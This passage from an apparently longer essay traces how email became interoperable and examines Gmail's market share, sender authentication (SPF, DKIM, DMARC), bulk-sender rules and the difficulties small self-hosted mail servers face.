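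The usual account is that these links to the internet also joined the commercial services to each other. One would expect this because a shared hub requires fewer links. Connecting 12 services directly takes 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 links, each with its own contract and its own translation of addresses. Connecting them through a hub takes 12 links, and each company only has to translate its own addresses to and from one common format. For the 18 systems that DASnet served, the numbers are 153 direct links and 18 hub links.

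For the first few years, though, the hub wasn't allowed to work this way. US government agencies paid for the internet's long-distance lines and restricted them mainly to research and other approved work. Westine and colleagues explain that they couldn't let their relay serve "simply as a bridge between two commercial systems", although it technically could. At least one end of each exchange had to be connected with an approved use. The rule was still in force on 9 August 1991, when Stephen Wolff of the National Science Foundation, which paid for the main backbone, described the MCI and CompuServe gateways in *Forwarded from PACS-L Digest* (1991). The two companies' systems couldn't exchange traffic over the internet or use it as a route to anywhere else. So in 1989 MCI customers became able to write to professors over the internet, but not to customers of other commercial services.

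The restriction was already under strain. Within hours of Wolff's message, Schoffstall replied that people at a meeting at the foundation that week had discussed an exchange point where all the commercial mail providers could pass messages to each other by SMTP, outside the government's rules. The company that ran the foundation's backbone liked the idea and said there was a lot of money to be made. Schoffstall added that, technically, anyone on the internet could already reach all of the services by SMTP. The same day, George Jones of Ohio State reported in a message of the same title (1991) that CompuServe had begun running its own gateway that month, with its own internet connection, and that the gateway was no longer an experiment.

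Congress then loosened the rules on commercial use, and by the mid-1990s the internet was fully commercial. Once the restriction was gone, the services didn't need new contracts with each other, because each company's gateway already connected to everyone else's. The usual account describes this mechanism correctly but dates it a few years too early. Public policy kept the services apart in those years, and without a policy change, neither the technology nor the companies' own choices would have been enough to connect them through the hub.

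### What opening did to the closed services

MCI Mail opened its network but still shut down in 2003. In a 1988 survey it had ranked fourth among mail services, with 100,000 active accounts and about $20 million in revenue, or $200 per account. EasyLink led with 175,000 accounts and $83 million. Schwantes argues that connection made MCI's price per message hard to justify, because its messages now looked much like those from services that didn't charge per message, and senders paid nothing directly for mail between internet domains. Hotmail and RocketMail began offering free web email in 1996 and 1997.

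The price of a message fell to zero, so interoperability didn't soften price competition here as the newer economic models predict. But MCI would probably have lost its per-message charge even if it had stayed closed, because its customers could have left for the internet. It could charge less as part of a large network or keep its price on a shrinking one.

X.400 fared no better, even though the biggest American services had agreed on it and the US government had written it into its purchasing rules. By the mid-1990s most organisations had dropped it for SMTP. In 1995 Boeing's computing staff were recommending internet mail as the company's long-term direction, though they expected to have to support both for the foreseeable future.

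Jack Haverty, who wrote an early version of the internet's software in 1977, offers an explanation in *deterioration of email* (2026). The US government had paid for versions of the software on many kinds of computer, and the designers made both the code and the specifications free. Universities taught with them, so companies could hire graduates who already knew them. Haverty is describing the internet's protocols in general and helped build them, so this is a participant's view, not a measured result. But it fits what happened to mail, where an expensive official standard lost to a free one.

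The fate of X.400 complicates the part of Kumar's argument that relies on inertia, because a whole layer of the mail system changed within about ten years. The change could be gradual because gateways translated between the old system and the new one (engineers had published rules for converting X.400 messages in 1986), so nobody had to switch on the same day as the people they wrote to. Email had 15 million users in 1989, by one estimate. Replacing SMTP today would mean moving several billion people, so inertia is surely a stronger protection now. But that protection comes from the size of the network, and a large provider willing to run a gateway for many years could get around some of it.

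### The largest providers before Gmail

Email was already open when Gmail appeared in 2004. AOL, the dial-up service that brought millions of American households online, was the best-known consumer email provider of the 1990s, and its members could write to internet addresses from early in the decade. Hotmail started in 1996, and Microsoft bought it in late 1997. Yahoo bought the company behind RocketMail that same year. Yahoo and Hotmail were the largest webmail services for most of the 2000s, and Gmail overtook both in about 2012.

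Each of these newcomers started with no users and needed mail from everyone else. A person who opened a Hotmail account in 1996 could write to AOL members on the first day, so AOL's size gave people little reason to choose it, as the backbone model predicts for a perfect link. Google therefore can't take credit for email's openness. Gmail relied on that openness to grow, and by the time Google could have done without other providers, people had been used to writing to any address for over a decade.

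None of the earlier leaders stopped accepting outside mail while it was ahead, which is mild evidence for Kumar's view. But AOL, Hotmail and Yahoo all had large competitors close behind them, and in nearly every version of the models, a leader in that position loses by cutting itself off. We can therefore infer little from their behaviour about what a provider with a much bigger lead would do.

### Refusing particular senders

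Providers did refuse mail, but they targeted individual senders. Cerf told Nextgov/FCW that nobody on the MCI team had thought of spam, because the people who built these systems trusted each other. MCI's charge per message would have discouraged bulk mail, but Cerf thought it would be impossible to enforce such a charge now, when anyone can set up a free mail server. Free sending and free entry made email open, and they also made it cheap to send advertisements to everyone on it.

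CompuServe took one of the first big bulk mailers to court. Cyber Promotions, run by Sanford Wallace, kept sending unsolicited advertisements to CompuServe's subscribers after CompuServe told it to stop and tried to filter the messages out. In February 1997 James Graham, a federal judge in Ohio, granted a preliminary injunction against Cyber Promotions in *CompuServe Incorporated v. Cyber Promotions, Inc* (1997), treating the messages as a trespass on CompuServe's computers. He accepted that a provider tacitly invites anyone to send mail to its subscribers when it connects to the internet, but ruled that it can withdraw the invitation from a particular sender by saying so.

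Under this reasoning, Alice's hosting company has no right to have its messages delivered to Gmail users, only an invitation that Google could end. But the ruling was a preliminary one by a single trial court, and the defendant was a bulk advertiser whose mail CompuServe's subscribers had complained about. It doesn't settle whether a dominant provider could turn away an ordinary small competitor to win its customers, which could raise questions of competition law that the spam case did not.

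The two refusals had opposite effects on the refusing provider's customers. In 1988 the aerospace firms wanted to reach people on other services, knew that their providers were preventing it, and forced a change. CompuServe's refusal spared its subscribers mail they didn't want, so only the sender seriously objected. A provider that blocks a small host and calls it spam control is likely to face as little objection from its users as CompuServe did, unless they find out that they are missing messages they wanted.

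These are only two cases, and both were recorded because someone powerful complained. If a provider had quietly stopped accepting mail from a host with a few hundred customers, newspapers would probably never have heard of it. The historical record will therefore make refusals look rarer, and more likely to be either justified or reversed, than they are. It also contains no case of a provider with anything like Gmail's share refusing all outside mail. EasyLink, the largest of the closed services, had about 15% of public mailboxes at a time when most people had no email.

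## How mail is divided among providers

Gmail looks dominant or modest depending on whether one counts domains, mailboxes or messages. A domain count records which company receives the mail for each name like small.example, a mailbox count records where people have their accounts, and a message count measures how much of the traffic involves each provider. Alice's domain might have five mailboxes and gmail.com has hundreds of millions, but each counts as one domain. Traffic is just as uneven across mailboxes, since a shop's ordering system may send more in an hour than Alice does in a year.

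Most researchers count domains because anyone can look up an MX record. Only the providers know how many mailboxes and messages they handle.

### Working out who runs a domain's mail

A program that read only the MX record for gsipartners.com would classify the firm as running its own server. Liu and colleagues traced the machine to Google because its network address belongs to Google, its greeting gives its name as mx.google.com, and it presents a security certificate for that name from a recognised authority.

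The network address alone can mislead too. Mail for beats24-7.com goes to an address that belongs to Google, but an email-security company rents the machine there. The record for jeniustoto.net leads to a Google address with no mail server. A server's greeting is better evidence, though operators can write anything in it, and a few had falsely written mx.google.com. Certificates are harder to fake, but the filtering company that receives mail for the University of Texas uses one in the university's name.

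Liu and colleagues therefore ranked the clues by reliability:

1. They grouped certificates that share machine names, so that a company with many certificates counts once.
2. For each address behind an MX record, they took the company from the certificate if it was valid, and otherwise from the greeting.
3. If neither settled the matter, they fell back on the name in the MX record.
4. They checked doubtful cases at the large providers, such as a server that calls itself Google's but sits outside Google's network.
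5. They assigned each domain to the company behind its most preferred MX record, and split the credit in a tie.

They tested this on 1,200 domains they had labelled by hand, and it failed on 21. Reading MX records alone did worse everywhere. It was right for only 40% of a random sample of .com domains whose MX records no other domain shared.

The main study, which Google helped to fund, covered June 2017 to June 2021. Among 93,538 domains that stayed on a list of the million most popular throughout, Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%. The combined share of the top five companies rose from 40.1% to 49.0%. The share of domains that ran their own server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, and more than a quarter of those that stopped doing so moved to Google or Microsoft.

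Two of the top five are the filtering companies Proofpoint and Mimecast. Spam Resource's *Who hosts mail for more domains* (2024) points out that a count of MX records misses any Google or Microsoft mailboxes behind these filters. All such counts therefore somewhat understate Google's and Microsoft's shares.

### The decline of self-hosting

Newer figures show a much steeper fall in self-hosting. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, used daily records of the million most popular domains, about 659,000 of which have MX records. In 2016, 44.6% of the domains with MX records ran their own mail server. By 18 July 2026, 22.4% did, and the figure had dropped half a percentage point in the previous month. Google received mail for 21.8% of the domains and Microsoft for 16.8%. Proofpoint came next among the companies Berezin could name, with 1.9%.

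Berezin runs the project at Live Direct Marketing, a company that presumably has a commercial interest in email. That interest seems less of a worry than the method, since the underlying records are public and Berezin publishes the server names that the software can't identify.

The method has three weaknesses. The figures before 2022 come from a different list of popular domains, so some of the fall may reflect the change of list. About 36,000 server names match none of Berezin's roughly 310 provider patterns. These include the names of regional hosting companies, company gateways and home-built servers, as well as mistakes, such as the 503 domains that list "localhost", a computer's name for itself, as their mail server. The most serious weakness is that Berezin classifies domains by the name in the MX record, so, as he acknowledges, a customer of Proofpoint or Mimecast who uses its own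 server names looks like a self-hoster. The same presumably applies to gsipartners.com.

This probably explains most of the gap between Berezin's 44.6% in 2016 and the 11.7% that Liu and colleagues found a year later. I would trust the direction both studies found but treat Berezin's figure as too high.

His shares for the two big providers are better supported. *They Will See Johnny's Message*, a study of encryption, probed the same kind of list in August and September 2026 and identified providers mainly by certificate, as Liu and colleagues had. It found about 146,500 domains at Google and between 103,000 and 114,000 at Microsoft, depending on the service measured. That is 22% for Google and 15% to 17% for Microsoft, out of the 666,181 domains with valid MX records.

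Trends are harder to establish across studies. Ruohonen's *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery via DNS MX* (2020) found that about 24% of 2.1 million popular domains had at least one MX record at Google or Microsoft in November 2019. Berezin compared this with his own combined figure of 38.6% and inferred a rise of about two points a year. But Liu and colleagues had already found a combined 39.3% in June 2021, among domains that stayed popular for four years. The choice of domains can evidently shift the result as much as several years of real change, so it is safer to compare years only within one study.

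### Thirty million domains

Google and Microsoft have smaller shares on a much larger list of domains. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) counted 30.3 million domains with working MX records on 8 May 2026, popular or not. Google received mail for 12.0% of them and Microsoft for 9.6%. Rob also gives a count of 4.5 million domains for Google once its alternative server names are merged, which would make 15%. GoDaddy, which sells domain names and web hosting, had another 4.5%. Rob treats these domains as resold Microsoft accounts, which would bring Microsoft's share past 14%. The top 20 providers together had 47%, and thousands of smaller hosts and self-run servers had the other 53%.

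| Domains counted | Date | Counted by | Google | Microsoft | Largest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular throughout 2017–2021 | June 2021 | Liu and colleagues | 28.5% | 10.8% | Yandex, 4.5% |
| Random .com | June 2021 | Liu and colleagues | 9.4% | 5.8% | GoDaddy, 29.0% |
| US government | June 2021 | Liu and colleagues | 9.6% | 32.1% | Barracuda, 8.0% |
| Most popular million | July 2026 | Berezin | 21.8% | 16.8% | Proofpoint, 1.9% |
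| 30.3 million of all kinds | May 2026 | Rob | 12.0% | 9.6% | GoDaddy, 4.5% |

Rob's likely explanation is that most domains belong to small businesses whose mailboxes came bundled with their website, while larger organisations buy office packages from Google or Microsoft. The random sample of .com domains that Liu and colleagues studied fits this. GoDaddy was far ahead in that sample, and only 0.3% of the domains ran their own mail server, compared with 7.9% of the popular ones. The large number of small domains therefore doesn't mean there are many independent mail operators. Some of these domains aren't used for mail at all. A company that parks unused names for their owners ranks eighth in Rob's table, with 1.2%.

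Counting mail servers instead of domains can double or triple Google's apparent share. APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023), a post by the security engineer Jan Schaumann, covered 203 million domains under endings such as .com and .org, 81 million of which had MX records. Schaumann gives Google 34%, but that total appears to count every Google server a domain lists, and a typical Google customer lists about five. Only 9.6 million domains named Google's main server, which is 12% of those with MX records, the same as Rob's figure three years later.

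Google barely leads Microsoft among the ten million most visited domains. In August 2024, Spam Resource found 827,073 with MX records at Google and 821,826 at Microsoft. Eleven months earlier, Google's lead was about 65,600 domains.

### Countries with strong local providers

Liu and colleagues also compared popular domains under fifteen country endings. Google and Microsoft together handled mail for 65% of those under Brazil's .br, compared with 39.3% of all the popular domains, and organisations in most of Europe, the Americas and Asia used them widely. Yandex led in Russia and Tencent in China, but neither had many customers elsewhere. Google and Microsoft had some business in Russia and very little in China. Liu and colleagues suggest that state security reviews may keep American providers out, but they couldn't separate the effect of these reviews from the ordinary advantages of a local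 firm.

Smaller countries have leading local providers too, at least by domain count. Schaumann checked 100,000 domains in each of three countries and found the hosting companies OVH and Gandi ahead of Google in France, One.com first in Sweden, and two Swiss firms in the top three in Switzerland. German hosts receive mail for more than 8% of the domains in Rob's count, and three of them are in the worldwide top ten.

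These figures mostly describe organisations' domains. A French baker with an address at OVH may well use Gmail at home.

### Counting mailboxes

Nobody outside a provider can count its mailboxes, because the MX record for gmail.com would look the same with ten users or a billion. The best starting point is still an estimate, based on Google's reported user count, that up to 63% of email users have a Gmail account. Gmail's share of mailboxes must be lower. If email users have two mailboxes each on average, and each Gmail user has one Gmail account, Gmail has up to about 32% of all mailboxes.

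Leaked logins provide a rough check. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* describes a collection of logins that criminals had published online. In November 2025, Hunt added it to Have I Been Pwned, Hunt's site for checking whether personal details have leaked. The collection contains 1.96 billion different addresses at 32 million domains. Gmail.com is the largest, with 394 million addresses, or 20%.

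This isn't a sample of active mailboxes. Some people Hunt asked about their leaked passwords had last used them ten or twenty years ago, so older providers are probably overrepresented. The 20% leaves out companies that use Gmail under their own domain names.

An older collection suggests how much age matters. Chris Partridge's *Most Popular Email Domains in Collections 1-5* ranked the domains in several large password leaks, the first of which Hunt processed in 2019. (He is not the Partridge who specified the MX record.) Yahoo came first with 3.6 billion entries, followed by Hotmail with 2.4 billion, Gmail with 2.2 billion and Russia's Mail.ru with 2.0 billion. Mail.ru was ahead of Gmail if its other two domains in the top ten, bk.ru and list.ru, are included. Two other Russian providers, Yandex and Rambler, were also in the top ten. The figures count entries rather than people, so an address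 that appears in ten leaks counts ten times. They are still the best evidence here that local providers have been strong in personal mail as well as business hosting.

Gmail probably has between a fifth and a third of the world's email addresses, and up to three-fifths of email users have an account there. The estimate of its share of addresses depends on a guess about how many addresses people have and on leaked data of mixed age. Neither leak gives a reliable current ranking of the providers that rank below Gmail.

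### Counting messages

The best evidence on messages comes from a regulatory dispute. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach consumers. Gmail met the size thresholds, with more than 45 million monthly users and more than 10,000 business users in the EU. Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked the European Commission to leave Gmail off the list anyway, arguing that it runs on open standards and its users can write to anyone.

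Alphabet supported this with figures from June 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.9.2023 designating Alphabet as a gatekeeper* (2023) reports that between 90% and 100% of the messages that consumers received in Gmail came from other providers' addresses, and at most 5% came from Gmail addresses, including those of businesses. The public version gives ranges to protect Alphabet's data. The Commission accepted the argument and left Gmail off its list.

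Alphabet had an obvious interest in reporting a low number, and the sample covered only an undisclosed number of days. But the regulator receiving the data could ask for more, and the result is plausible because a person may get dozens of newsletters, receipts and notices for each message from a friend, and large senders rarely send these from a Gmail account.

The decision also gives Google a reason to stay open that the economic models leave out. The Commission wrote that it may reconsider the decision if Gmail changes substantially, for example by making it harder for its users to exchange messages with users of other services. A total cut-off would clearly qualify, but a worse connection with one small host might not, since the example refers to the service as a whole or to its relevant features.

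Google's share of mail is different for someone who doesn't use Gmail. Hill (2014), who had run a personal mail server for almost 15 years, wanted to know how much of that mail Google had anyway. Hill's friend Peter Eckersley, of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had argued that avoiding Gmail was pointless if all one's friends used it. Hill wrote a program to check every message in the inbox since April 2004. It searched for Google's computers in the headers, which record the computers that handled each message, so it also caught people who used Gmail with an address at their own domain. It left out mailing lists because they often hide where a message started.

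About a third of the mail came from Google. That total included automatic messages from banks and shops, so Hill separately counted the messages that received a reply. Google delivered 57% of those in 2013 and 51% in the first months of 2014. Its share was more than a third in every year since 2006 and more than half since 2010. Hill assumed that a reply to a message from Google went back to Google.

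Hill's data covers one person's correspondents, and other people's circles differ. *Communications Stats*, a page hosted by the French engineering school INSA Lyon, uses an adapted version of Hill's program on mail going back to 1998. Google's share was about 15% overall and had been falling from 25%. The author's employer had about 90%, because most of the mail passed through work accounts.

Alphabet's figure covers all arriving mail, so it is weak evidence of who Gmail users write to. In Hill's inbox, counting only answered mail raised Google's share from a third to a half. Gmail-to-Gmail traffic is probably well above 5% of the messages people write to each other, but Alphabet's published figures don't separate out personal mail.

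### Which count to compare with 50%

In the backbone models, a total cut-off can be profitable only if the largest network has more than half of the installed base, measured in customers. The equivalent for email is a provider's share of people or, failing that, of mailboxes. Domain shares of 12% or 22% therefore don't show whether a provider is below half. Moving gmail.com's hundreds of millions of accounts to another company would change Rob's count by one domain in 30 million.

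Gmail may have more than half of all email users, though those who also have an account elsewhere aren't on Google's network alone. Its share of email addresses is probably below half. The evidence isn't enough to settle whether Gmail has a majority, and Kumar's argument would be fragile if it depended on this number.

It doesn't have to, because the models assume that customers value every contact equally. A Gmail user cut off from all outside mail might still be able to reach 63% of the people on email, but by Alphabet's figures would lose at least 90% of their incoming messages. Much of the lost mail would be advertising, but some would be mail the user needs. The number of messages is the best guide to how much a total cut-off would hurt Gmail's own users, and it strongly supports Kumar.

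It gives small providers no such protection. Proton Mail, Tutanota and Fastmail, three of the best-known independents, together receive mail for about 0.35% of the domains in Rob's count. If Gmail refused mail from all three, most of its users would probably not notice.

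## How hard it is for a small server to reach Gmail users

Because Gmail's own users give small hosts so little protection, those hosts depend on how Google's spam filters treat a server with little traffic. Besides the text of a message, the filters weigh whether the sender can prove which domain it comes from and how that domain and server have behaved before. A competent operator can set up the proof in an afternoon, but building a good record takes much longer, and some operators say they never manage it.

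### Why providers filter

A mail server accepts connections from strangers, sending a message costs almost nothing, and the mail provider can only judge what arrives. The owner of a closed system, by contrast, can see all its users and eject the ones who misbehave, as John Levine pointed out in a July 2026 reply to Haverty on the internet history mailing list.

In *The Death of Decentralized Email*, Jameson Lopp, who worked for ten years at a company that sends marketing email for other firms, describes how defences against spam grew. In the 1980s administrators relayed each other's mail as a favour. In the 1990s spammers began giving these servers one message to send to thousands of recipients, leaving the owners to pay for the sending. Administrators stopped relaying for strangers, then refused mail from servers that still did, and shared lists of servers to block. Some list keepers added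 whole ranges of addresses instead of just the offender's. When spammers moved on to infected home computers, many internet providers blocked outgoing mail connections from homes. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Outlook.com may still refuse connections from the changing addresses that home users usually get. By Lopp's figures, spam peaked at 89% of all email in 2010 and still makes up more than half.

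In 1997 Adam Back published an alternative called hashcash, in which the sender's computer solves a small puzzle for every recipient, so that sending one message takes little computation and sending a million takes a prohibitive amount. But a receiver who required hashcash would have lost all legitimate mail from people whose software didn't support it yet. Nearly everyone would have had to switch at about the same time, whereas any administrator could install a blocklist alone.

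### Proving where a message came from

SMTP itself lets anyone connect to Google's server and give alice@small.example as the sender. Three checks added later make this harder, all using records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system. Suppose Alice's hosting company sends her mail from a server at the internet address 192.0.2.10.

1. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) is a list of permitted servers. The record for small.example lists 192.0.2.10. When a server hands Google a message with a return address at small.example, Google looks up the list and checks that the connection comes from an address on it.
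2. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is a signature. The hosting company keeps a secret key and publishes the matching public key under small.example. Its server computes a signature from the message text and some of the header lines and attaches it. Google fetches the public key and verifies the signature, which fails if anyone has altered the signed parts on the way.
3. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) ties these checks to the address that Bob sees. It is needed because the return address can differ from the one on the From line, and because a spammer can sign a message "from Alice" with the spammer's own domain. A message passes DMARC only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the domain on the From line. The owner also publishes a policy that tells receivers how to treat mail that fails: do nothing ("none"), treat it as suspicious, which usually means the spam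 folder ("quarantine"), or refuse it ("reject").

Alice's host can do all this with a few short records and free software. *Four modern mail systems for self-hosting*, by SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, compares four packages that support these standards from the start and calls the selection remarkably good.

Authentication checks establish who sent a message, but a spammer can register a domain and pass all of them. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through residential proxies, which route a customer's traffic through other people's home connections. Of the failed deliveries, 69.5% were due to the message's content, 30.2% to the address being on a blocklist, and only 0.3% to a failed authentication check.

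### How Yahoo's policy broke mailing lists

In April 2014, during a wave of spam with forged Yahoo addresses, Yahoo changed the DMARC policy for yahoo.com to "reject". AOL did the same within weeks. This stopped the forgeries at any provider that followed the policy, but it also stopped some genuine mail.

Suppose Carol writes from her Yahoo address to a gardening list. The list's server adds a footer and sends her message on to the members. The message now comes from a server Yahoo hasn't authorized, so it can't pass SPF for yahoo.com, and the footer has broken Yahoo's DKIM signature. It therefore fails DMARC, and Gmail refuses it, as Yahoo has asked. Some list software counts refusals and drops members whose mail keeps bouncing, so Gmail users could lose their subscriptions because Carol posted.

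Many list operators responded by replacing the author's address on the From line with the list's own. Yahoo kept its policy, though it concedes in its *FAQs* that the policy can interfere with "some long-standing uses of identities" that the user has authorised. No standards body had required any of this. An industry group wrote DMARC, which wasn't an IETF standard at the time.

This counts somewhat against Kumar's argument that a provider suffers when it cuts its users off from others. Yahoo's own users also lost contact, since their posts didn't reach list members elsewhere, but the volunteers who ran the lists were the ones who adapted. Google later chose the milder "quarantine" policy for gmail.com, and it exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the rule that the From line must match.

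### The rules for bulk senders

Ten years after Yahoo's change, the large providers began requiring other people's domains to authenticate their mail. Google's *Email sender guidelines* took effect on 1 February 2024, and Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* followed the same month with nearly identical terms. On 2 April 2025, Microsoft announced similar rules for its consumer addresses (outlook.com, hotmail.com and live.com) in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). Apple's iCloud Mail also required authentication by then, so the four largest consumer providers all did, according to Spam Resource's *Microsoft Joins the Club* (2025).

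| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | "Significant volume", with no number | Over 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts |
| Bulk senders need | SPF, DKIM, DMARC, one-click unsubscribe for marketing | SPF, DKIM, DMARC, one-click unsubscribe for marketing | SPF, DKIM, DMARC |
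| Everyone needs | SPF or DKIM, matching forward and reverse address records, encrypted connection | SPF or DKIM, matching forward and reverse address records | Valid reverse address records |
| Limit on spam reports | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% | Not specified |

(A reverse record leads from a server's internet address back to its name. Usually only the company that supplies the address can set it.)

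A DMARC policy of "none" meets all three companies' requirements. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that messages from all of a domain's subdomains count together, and that a domain is permanently considered a bulk sender once it reaches the threshold.

In November 2025, Google stepped up its temporary and permanent refusals of mail that breaks the rules. Microsoft's position is less clear. BetaNews reported on 5 May 2025, in *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules*, that failing messages would bounce instead of going to the junk folder. But according to Microsoft's *Postmaster* page in August 2026, they would still go to the junk folder for now and be refused "shortly". Yahoo's rules had not changed when Palisade (2026), an email security vendor, checked them in late July.

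Google applies its rules to mail sent to free personal accounts but not to mail sent to organisations that pay for its office package. Microsoft made the same exception. A staff member explained on its *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* page that business mail takes complex routes that can break DMARC, so the company would extend the rules later. One Outlook user complained on the same page that messages from a major journal had stopped arriving, and that the user had learned of a vital one only because a collaborator on Gmail forwarded it.

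### What domain owners did

Many domain owners responded, mostly by doing the minimum. In July 2026 Berezin counted 458,467 domains with a DMARC record among the million most popular, or up to 70% of the popular domains that receive mail. Earlier studies collected in *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022) had found DMARC records on about 1% of popular domains in 2015 and 5.1% in 2018. SPF is older and requires less of the owner, and *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5% of 12 million domains of all kinds.

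Only 46.9% of the domains with a DMARC record enforce it, which Berezin defines as asking receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. About a fifth of the records contain only a version label and the policy "none", with no address for reports. Berezin sees a jump in adoption when the 2024 rules arrived and concludes that domain owners did only what the rules required.

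This can be sensible for a small operator. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family members, commented under Berezin's article that Google already files much of the family's mail as spam and that a stricter policy might make things worse. Berezin replied that quarantine is safer than it feels, except for mail sent through mailing lists.

Google and Yahoo set these conditions only for mail sent to their own servers, but domain owners across the internet changed their records to meet them. The conditions were easy to meet and the same for everyone, so they did little to keep small hosts out.

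### Reputation

A host that passes every check still has to earn a good reputation. Yahoo bases its scores on the server's address, the domain, the links in a message and the whole network the server belongs to, among other things. Gmail also scores entire internet providers, according to *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, and a low score can get any mail from that provider's network blocked. The reputation of Alice's host therefore depends partly on the other customers of the company that rents it the server.

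Google advises senders to start with a low volume, increase it slowly and keep it steady. Senders who mail daily can increase their volume faster than those who mail weekly, and suddenly doubling it can trigger rate limits. Yahoo warns that a burst of activity can make a sender look like a hacked account. A shop that emails receipts every day can easily follow this advice. If Alice's choir sends 400 invitations twice a year, its server appears to go quiet for months and then suddenly mail hundreds of people.

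Even a filter with no bias against small senders would take much longer to trust them. Suppose that 95% of unfamiliar servers belong to spammers, and that recipients report 2% of spam messages but only 0.1% of honest ones. After n messages without a report, the odds that a server is honest are

(5/95) × (0.999/0.98)ⁿ

An engineer who wants to be 95% sure needs odds of 95 to 5, which takes about 307 messages. A shop that sends 300 messages a day to Gmail users reaches that number on the second day. If Alice's server sends five a week, it needs about fourteen months. The percentages are invented and real filters use many more signals, but the difference in waiting time comes from volume alone.

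The limit on spam reports is also harder on small senders. Google calculates the rate daily, so if a sender delivers fewer than 334 messages to Gmail users in a day, a single report puts the rate above 0.3%.

Google doesn't accept requests to put a mail provider on an approved list. According to its FAQ, only bulk senders who meet all the rules are eligible for help with delivery problems, which leaves out a host that sends 50 messages a day. Yahoo has a form for new senders, and Microsoft offers support to senders who follow its policies. In IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*, the head of a four-person firm whose mail landed in spam describes filling in Google's form as "literally just screaming into the void".

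### Delivery tests

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how often mail from new or low-volume servers reaches Gmail inboxes. Such a test would need many small servers, identical messages, fresh accounts at several providers and a comparison group that sends through a large host. Four studies are closely related, but none measures this rate.

*Forward Pass* (2023) comes closest, though it was a study of security holes in email forwarding. The researchers ran their own mail servers under their own domains, opened accounts at 16 major providers, and sent legitimate messages that passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Some providers, including Gmail and Outlook, put mail from new domains in the spam folder until users had interacted with it. After the researchers marked those messages as "not spam", their legitimate mail reached the inbox at every provider.

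So a new server can get through if the recipient looks for the first message. The researchers did this in their own accounts, but Bob would have to know that Alice had written. The researchers also didn't report how many messages it took to get through, or whether other Gmail users would then have received mail from the same domain in their inboxes.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested delivery in the opposite direction. Between July 2020 and October 2021, they asked volunteers to write to eleven addresses they had set up in different ways. They analysed 4,660 messages from 622 people at 436 mostly small providers. They measured whether those providers could reach the researchers' servers, so the results are not evidence about Gmail's filters.

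A neutral rule can hurt small operators more than large ones. When researchers set their server to require an encrypted connection, spam fell by more than 65%. Mail from all 13 large providers they tested still got through, but mail from 44 of the 436 others did not. Google now requires encryption for mail to personal accounts. Greylisting, a gentler measure, refuses every message at first and accepts it on a later attempt, which many spammers never make. It cut spam by 36.9% and lost mail from only four of the 436 providers.

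The other two sources are companies that sell help with delivery. In early 2025, Postmastery (2025) found that Google accepted 99.42% of messages, Yahoo 99.82% and Outlook 99.86%. These figures describe large senders, and an accepted message can still land in spam. Unspam Email's *2025 Email Deliverability Benchmark Report* (2026) measured the share of messages that reached the inbox. Gmail's share fell from 87.5% in May 2025 to 63.5% in December, while Yahoo's stayed between 45% and 50% in the second half of the year. People who pay to test their mail may already suspect trouble, so these percentages don't describe ordinary senders. Still, Yahoo was stricter than Gmail despite being much smaller, which would be surprising if filtering were mainly a way for the dominant provider to hurt competitors.

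### What operators report

Self-hosting hasn't been properly tested, so the dispute over it rests on personal accounts. Fenollosa gave up self-hosting in 2022 after 23 years. He had configured everything correctly and still lost mail. Levine wrote in July 2026 that, despite the complaints about Google, Outlook and Yahoo, "it's still quite possible" to set up a small server and exchange mail with them. His scripts for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, mostly automate the setup on a rented machine.

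Other operators have had similarly mixed results. zarrro (2017) warned in *Federation in social networks, why it's never going to work* that mail from a new server would very likely end up in Gmail's spam folder. When Aral Balkan, a software developer, shared Fenollosa's essay on Mastodon, several people replied that they had given up too. Of the others who replied, one needed an account at a large provider only once every month or two, and another had no more trouble after asking for a reverse DNS record and writing politely to a filtering company. On Hacker News in August 2026, a commenter who had hosted mail for about 35 years said it usually arrived, even at Microsoft and Google.

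Such reports lean towards complaints, but the positive ones aren't reliable either. People who think their mail arrives may be wrong, because they get an error message if the receiving server refuses a message but nothing if the message goes to spam.

Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of mail people send. Gmail is less likely to filter out mail from addresses in the recipient's contacts, so someone who mostly writes to friends will have few problems. One of Balkan's correspondents first contacts people by means other than email for this reason. Fenollosa's examples include purchase receipts, medical appointments and notices to a company's customers, and much of that goes to people who have never written back. But Fenollosa's personal mail had delivery problems too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

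A server's IP address also affects whether its mail is accepted. Levine's scripts can configure a server correctly, but they can't give it an address with no history of spam and no spammers at nearby addresses. Vadosware's reply to Fenollosa is titled *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest*. The software has become easy to set up, but other companies decide whether to accept the server's mail. As a compromise, some operators receive mail on their own server and send it through a larger service.

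A small server can probably still exchange mail with Gmail users who know its owner, but it is a poor choice for a business that has to reach strangers reliably.

### Strategy or side effect

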